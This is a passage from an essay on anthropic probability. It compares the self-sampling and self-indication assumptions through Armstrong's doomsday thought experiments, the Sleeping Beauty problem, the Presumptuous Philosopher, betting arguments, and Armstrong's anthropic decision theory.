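This calculation also applies the SSA formula directly. The experimenter is presumably an observer, so if he belongs to the reference class, the answer in F is already 66%. The calculation also has the same form as the observer-moment formula, with 100a/b in place of M. For someone who knows that the killing is over, the moments before it play the same role as outsiders.

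In 1996, Bostrom listed a "no-outsiders requirement" among the hidden assumptions of the doomsday argument. Without outsiders, the argument raises the odds of a total of 100 billion humans, relative to 100 trillion, by a factor of a thousand. If there are also 100 trillion outsiders, perhaps on other planets, who exist whether or not humanity dies out soon, that factor falls to about two.

A defender of SSA might welcome this, since it brings SSA close to Armstrong's conclusion without SIA. Carlsmith finds such appeals to outsiders fairly ad hoc, and they leave SSA's answers unchanged in thought experiments with no outsiders. They also make your credence about a door depend on how many people live on other planets and whether those people are enough like you to belong in your reference class.

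### Killing someone and never creating her

Carlsmith reduces Armstrong's chain to a version of case B and a version of case F, with one person in a red jacket and nine in blue. Under SIA, you should be 10% confident that your jacket is red in both cases. Under SSA with a fixed reference class of people, you should be 10% confident if the others are killed and 50% confident if God never creates them. Carlsmith doubts that this difference can matter, since either way you know you are not one of the missing people.

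To a defender of SSA, this difference is what should matter, because the rule depends on your share of all the observers who ever exist. That total includes someone who lived for an hour but not someone God never created. Carlsmith's intuition is a reason to dislike the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is inconsistent. Armstrong conceded to the reader who stopped at D that SIA and its denial are both logically coherent, and said that they amount to different priors about being alive.

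The philosopher Cian Dorr had made a similar argument in 2002 about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, a drug erases her memory of that day, and she wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2 and "thirders" say 1/3.

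In Dorr's variant, Sleeping Beauty wakes on both days whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it lands heads, she gets a weaker drug, and her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. During that first minute, the four possibilities (heads or tails, Monday or Tuesday) each have a probability of 1/4. If the minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. The other three possibilities remain equally likely, so heads has a probability of 1/3. Dorr saw no relevant difference between this variant and the original problem, where she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads.

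Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, accepts the 1/3 in the variant but denies that it carries over to the original problem. In the variant, Beauty might have found out that it was Tuesday and the coin had landed heads. When the memories don't come, she can rule that out. In the original problem she could never have made that discovery, so she has nothing to update on.

Of the available replies to Armstrong, this one gives the best reason for stopping at a particular place. In cases B to D, you were awake while it was still open whether you would die, and then you found out that you hadn't. Nobody is ever in that position in E, so Bradley's reasoning puts the break between D and E, as in the second row of the table. The problem is that the break is abrupt. You should say 99% if the victims wake for one second before they die, but 50% if they die one second before they would have woken. Counting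 observer-moments smooths out the jump, but it brings back the doubts about a fair coin.

Dorr's later note, *A challenge for halfers*, gives a reason to doubt that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes. Suppose she has a skylight, and the weather each day is equally likely to be in any of n states. On waking, she learns that she is awake at least once in this particular weather, which is more probable if she wakes twice. If she updates on that fact alone, her credence in heads is n/(3n − 1). This is 1/2 for one kind of weather, 2/5 for two, and close to 1/3 for many.

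Dorr thinks it absurd that the weather should matter, especially if Beauty wakes with her eyes shut and knows that whatever she sees on opening them will lower her credence. Case F has the same feature. If the rooms differ in small ways, somebody is almost 99 times as likely on heads as on tails to wake to exactly what you see. SSA still gives 50%, because the expected share of people who see it is the same on heads and tails. But a defender of SSA then has to say that this share is what counts, and can't just say that somebody was bound to wake up.

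Dorr's position, however, only partly supports Armstrong's. In a footnote to the same note, he says that 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected total amount of conscious, rational life in the universe doesn't depend on the coin. If Beauty knows that she is the only rational being and that tails would double her conscious life, he thinks she should answer 1/2. He thinks that answering 1/3 even then would require an implausible bias towards more populous worlds. By the same reasoning, someone in case F with nobody outside the rooms should answer 50%.

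## What accepting the conclusion costs, and how Armstrong's view changed

If answering 99% in case F commits you to something unbelievable, you can also reason backwards that one of Armstrong's steps from A to F must be wrong, even if you can't say which. Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher is the best-known attempt to show such a commitment.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

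It is the year 2100, and physicists have two candidates left for a theory of everything. The small theory says the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the large theory says it contains a trillion times as many. The physics favours neither, so the physicists prepare a simple experiment to rule one out. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the large theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

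The philosopher has applied the SIA formula correctly. This is case F with two physical theories in place of the coin and a trillion in place of 99. Knowing your place in the order of human births cancels SIA's effect in the doomsday argument, but not here. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, point out that you would need to know your place among all observers in the cosmos to cancel it.

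Olum accepts that the philosopher is right. He reasons from a case called God's Coin Toss, which is his chimpanzee example with people instead of chimpanzees. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, Leslie and Bostrom say you should be 99% confident of heads, while Olum says 50%. He also argues that unless possible people count in the same way as actual ones, the risk of a disaster could depend on how you interpret quantum mechanics. If the toss is a quantum event and every outcome happens in some branch of reality, both groups exist and the doomsday shift disappears.

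Olum accepts another awkward result, which Leslie had raised. Marochnik proposed that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, and the Sun is close to that distance. Leslie thought this should count as strong support for the theory. Under SIA, a theory with so few planets starts out much less probable than one with planets everywhere, and the successful prediction only offsets that disadvantage. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive.

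Armstrong suggests a way to soften the philosopher's conclusion. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you will probably refuse, which suggests you think the chance he will pay is below 10%. You would also refuse if he offered $10 million, so you must think the chance is below one in ten million. Perhaps a cosmological theory should likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. This lower prior would cancel the extra weight that the self-indication assumption gives to a theory with a larger universe.

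Bostrom and Ćirković reply that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions and has little to do with how much matter a theory posits. They also change the example so that the handicap no longer helps. Two theories now agree on the size of the universe, but one packs observers a trillion times more densely. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that an experiment will favour the dense theory, and he loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result. Since he began with odds of a trillion to one for the dense theory, he still favours it by a million to one and gladly bets again.

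If Olum instead penalised theories for their number of observers, the penalty would cancel SIA's bonus in every case, and the doomsday argument would return. A defender of SIA therefore does better to accept the philosopher's conclusion.

Carlsmith comes close to accepting the conclusion, though he stops short of saying that we should. He thinks that accepting it gives us a simple theory that settles many other puzzles, while rejecting it leads to endless complications. He also notes that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose you are 90% confident in SIA and would otherwise think the sparse and dense theories equally likely. A simple average then gives the sparse theory a probability of about 5%, and the experiment raises its odds to more than 50,000 to 1. This makes the philosopher more sensible, but only because he no longer relies on SIA alone.

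### What the alternatives cost

The philosopher's overconfidence counts against SIA only if some rival does better. Adelstein argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) that anyone who holds a rival view must accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions. On any view where a larger population doesn't make your existence more likely, nothing cancels the evidence that an early birth gives for a short future.

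Adelstein imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If 100 billion people will ever have lived in that case, and 100 trillion otherwise, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. In a more extreme example, humanity will have an unimaginably large number of descendants unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. A believer in the doomsday argument should expect the flushes. Bostrom had earlier imagined Adam resolving to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. By the same reasoning, Adam should expect the deer to appear.

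You can't coherently avoid all this by refusing to change your mind when you learn that you were born early, because a late birth would prove that the future was long. Answering 1/2 both before and after you see a black beard is incoherent in the same way.

SIA also implies high confidence in some unlikely events, but only past ones. If a run of royal flushes in a poker game a century ago would have hugely increased the population, SIA implies that the run probably happened. Adelstein finds this tolerable because we often infer improbable past events from present evidence, whereas future events can't have left us evidence. SSA has presumptuous consequences about the past as well. If archaeologists found signs of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, SSA would give us strong reason to doubt that those people existed, because it would be surprising for us to be born after so many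 others.

Adelstein's positive argument for the philosopher is less persuasive. Adelstein imagines a vast number of eggs, each of which might hatch into a person. If you hatch, you have evidence that many eggs hatched, and this is especially clear if everyone first spent a few seconds inside the egg wondering whether they would hatch. Adelstein says those few seconds can't matter. This is the same as Armstrong's step from D to E, and anyone who rejects that step, as Bradley does, will say that they do matter.

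SIA is also less reassuring about extinction than Armstrong promised. Adelstein discusses Katja Grace's 2010 argument about why we see no aliens. Some obstacle presumably stops most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If it comes after our stage, there are more civilisations like ours, so SIA favours an obstacle still ahead of us. *SIA doomsday*, a LessWrong post, makes a different argument of this kind, based on random changes in a planet's population. Adelstein answers Grace partly by saying that SIA favours an infinite universe, which would contain infinitely many people like us wherever the obstacle lies.

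### Infinite populations

That answer raises SIA's worst technical problem. In *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998), a message to the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom noted that if an infinite universe has any prior probability above zero, SIA increases that probability to one.

SIA can also fail for a finite population if its expected size is infinite. In an extended version of the earlier two-toss example, someone keeps tossing the coin until it lands heads, and the number of observers doubles with each tail. Multiplying each outcome's prior by its number of observers then gives 1/2 for every outcome. These weights add up to infinity, so you cannot rescale them to add up to one, and SIA gives no probabilities.

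Adelstein welcomes the infinite population and argues that SIA even supports the view that every possible person exists, which some philosophers hold for other reasons. This may make the conclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't solve the mathematical problem.

### Whether bets settle the colour of the door

Several of Armstrong's readers tried to settle the matter with bets. One proposed running case F 10,000 times and finding 100 random people still in their rooms who think red and blue equally likely. Each would stake $1 to win $10 if their door is red. Someone betting against them might collect $1 from 98 of them and pay $10 to two, for a profit of $78.

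The reader who stopped the chain at D objected that this method samples people when it should sample trials. Half the trials produce 99 people and half produce one, so people picked at random nearly always come from the large groups. If you instead pick a trial and then one person from it, and do this a hundred times, about 50 of the people you pick will have red doors.

This reader also thought that knowing about other trials changes the right answer. With two trials, there is a 25% chance that both produce only a red door, a 25% chance that both produce only blue doors, and a 50% chance of one of each, in which case 99 of the 100 people have blue doors. Treating yourself as a random pick from everyone in both trials gives

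P(blue) = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.745

So the probability rises from 50% for one trial to 74.5% for two and approaches 99% as the number of trials grows, while SIA gives 99% for any number of trials.

Someone asked how people in another trial could matter if you know that you are in the second one. The reader answered that the results of the other trials matter, but not which trial you are in. After correcting an error, the reader found that your credence in blue should be about 2/3 if the other trial produced a red door, and 98% if it produced 99 blue doors. These are the values SSA gives for one outsider and for 99. They are consistent, but they make your credence about the colour of your door depend on a separate coin that had no influence on that colour.

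Leslie accepted something similar. Olum reports that Leslie gave up the doomsday conclusion for repeated experiments but denied that bets over many repetitions determine the probability in a single one. The 10,000 trials therefore can't refute him, because they show only that answering 99% wins the most money across all the people, which he could grant.

Academician offered a different bet to the reader who had objected at case B. After the killing, you must guess the colour of your door. You get $1.50 for correctly guessing red, $1 for correctly guessing blue and a terrible beating if you are wrong. Academician would guess blue, because if everyone guesses red, there is an even chance that 99 people get beaten. The objector would guess red, but thought the test unfair because many more people collect when blue is right. In the objector's version, all the survivors vote, and the majority's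 guess decides what happens to one third party. Either guess is then right half the time and red pays more, so Academician agreed to vote red.

Academician had the same information about the door in both versions, and only the way the payoffs were added up changed. So you can't infer from a bet how confident someone is that the door is blue unless you specify whose gains count.

### Deciding without a probability for the door

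Armstrong came to think his own argument had a flaw of this kind. A note at the top of *Avoiding doomsday* says that another post has superseded it, and he has named *Dead men tell tales: falling out of love with SIA* as the post where he found the problem. He said that, roughly speaking, he had failed to consider cases like a puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, in which the experimenter neither creates nor kills anyone.

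In one version of the puzzle, ten people who care about a charity sit in separate rooms. An experimenter flips a coin and picks one of them at random to be a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. If the deciders all say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way. Beforehand, you should plan to say no, since yes is worth only $550 on average. But once you learn that you are a decider, tails is 90% likely, and yes seems to be worth $910.

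Nobody disputes the 90%, yet a group that acts on it this way gives the charity less on average. Now suppose that only deciders benefit from the donation. Beforehand, saying yes is then worth an average of $455 to each person and saying no is worth $350, so they should plan to say yes. Armstrong thought his argument for SIA resembled this second version, and he had left out the version where everyone shares the benefit.

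In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), a revision of a 2011 paper, Armstrong looks for the right decision without asking how likely you are to be one person or another. The theory uses the ordinary chance of each world, people's preferences, and the fact that identical people will decide alike. You look for the policy you would have wanted everyone in your position to follow if you could have committed them to it in advance. In case F nobody exists in advance, so Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter if the choices, consequences and chances are the same.

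Suppose that everyone who wakes in case F can pay x for a ticket that pays 1 if their door is blue. If they all buy, 99 people gain 1 − x each on heads, and one person loses x on tails. For people who value the total gain, buying is worth

½ × 99(1 − x) − ½ × x = ½(99 − 100x)

so they will pay up to 0.99. For people who value the average gain, it is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

so they will pay up to 0.50. The first group bets as if it accepted SIA and the second as if it accepted SSA, although both treat the coin as fair. If people also average over M outsiders, the highest price they will pay equals SSA's credence in blue with M outsiders in the reference class. Armstrong suggests that the trouble over choosing a reference class corresponds to a familiar difficulty for anyone who values average welfare, which is deciding whose welfare to include.

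How much selfish people will pay depends on the kind of selfishness. Suppose the one person created on tails is equally likely to be any of the 99 who would exist on heads. If you are what Armstrong calls physically selfish, you care only about one particular individual, and a tails world containing somebody else doesn't matter to you. You then have a 1/2 chance of gaining and only a 1/198 chance of losing x, so you will pay up to 0.99. If you are psychologically selfish, you also care about whoever exists on tails, since that person is mentally identical to you, and you will pay up to 0.50.

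In the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, according to Armstrong's paper, a philosopher who values everyone's total winnings will bet at enormous odds on the larger universe, because all his copies there win too, while a selfish one will bet at even odds. By the paper's own classification, the second claim is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish, since a physically selfish one bets like the altruist. *Anthropic reasoning and perspective based arguments* instead holds that pure self-interest gives no rational answer to such bets.

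The theory also has to cover people who are not identical. Armstrong proposes that they adopt any assumption about how their decisions are connected that comes true if they all believe it. For example, two people who value a ticket slightly differently can assume that they will both buy it if it is cheap enough and both refuse it if it is too expensive. He leaves open how they should divide the gains when several such assumptions would work and each person prefers a different one.

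### Doomsday as a matter of preferences

Armstrong (2017), in *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, found a counterpart to the doomsday argument in this theory. Someone who values average welfare cares less about a prize that arrives only if humanity survives, because the larger population dilutes it. Let p be the probability of survival, Ω the total number of humans if we survive and ω the total if we don't. An observer who mistakenly thought that this person valued total welfare would infer from her bets a survival probability of

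p′ = (p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω]

With even odds and total populations of 100 billion and 100 trillion, p′ is about 0.1%. Someone who values average welfare therefore bets as if doom were 99.9% likely, the same figure as in the original doomsday argument, although she thinks the chance is 50%. Armstrong concluded that the risk was no higher and that her bets only reflected an oddity of valuing averages. When a reader asked whether we should still act as if the risk were higher, he said that someone who consistently values average welfare should, but someone who values total welfare should not.

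In the same discussion, Armstrong said that he rejected anthropic probabilities altogether. He argued that if you have an exact copy, you control both bodies, and asking which one you are is meaningless until you say what decision depends on the answer. Adelstein's dilemma therefore doesn't apply to him, because it applies to people who assign such probabilities. Seven philosophy journals had rejected the paper. Armstrong thought this was partly because philosophers in this area were working on probabilities and he had dismissed their question.

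He later returned to the probabilities, treating them as correct answers to different questions. In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, Armstrong (2019) imagines running human history many times, with half the runs ending at a total of 200 billion people and half at 200 trillion. He first asks what proportion of people with a birth rank of 108.5 billion live in a run with the smaller total. Each run contains exactly one such person, so the answer is one half, as under SIA. He then imagines picking one person at random from each run. Among the runs where that person has this birth rank, about 99.9% have the smaller total, as under SSA.

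The second question would suit someone a time traveller had picked at random from all of history, and Armstrong says such a person should worry. Nobody picked us that way, so he thinks the doomsday argument answers the wrong question. Leslie could reply that counting people across many runs assumes repetition, which he considered irrelevant to a single history. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* avoids that dispute by separating out the problems in which you know which person you are. Ordinary Bayesian updating is enough for these and agrees with SIA. The doomsday argument is one of them, but Sleeping Beauty is not, and neither is case F if the people in the rooms are exact copies.

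A commenter on the 2019 post challenged Armstrong with a case involving four infinite universes. In the first, nearly all civilisations die young, and in the second, many spread across galaxies. The other two match these except that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 30 degrees above absolute zero, instead of the 3 we measure. Somewhere in these hotter universes, people keep measuring 3 degrees by accident. We ought to be able to conclude scientifically that we don't live there, but counting people like us can't rule the hotter universes out, because all four contain infinitely many such people. Comparing the share of observers who are like us does rule them out, but it also favours the universe where civilisations die young, which brings back the doomsday argument. Armstrong suggested counting only the people within a certain distance of each observer, but he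 conceded that in general the infinite case remained unsolved.
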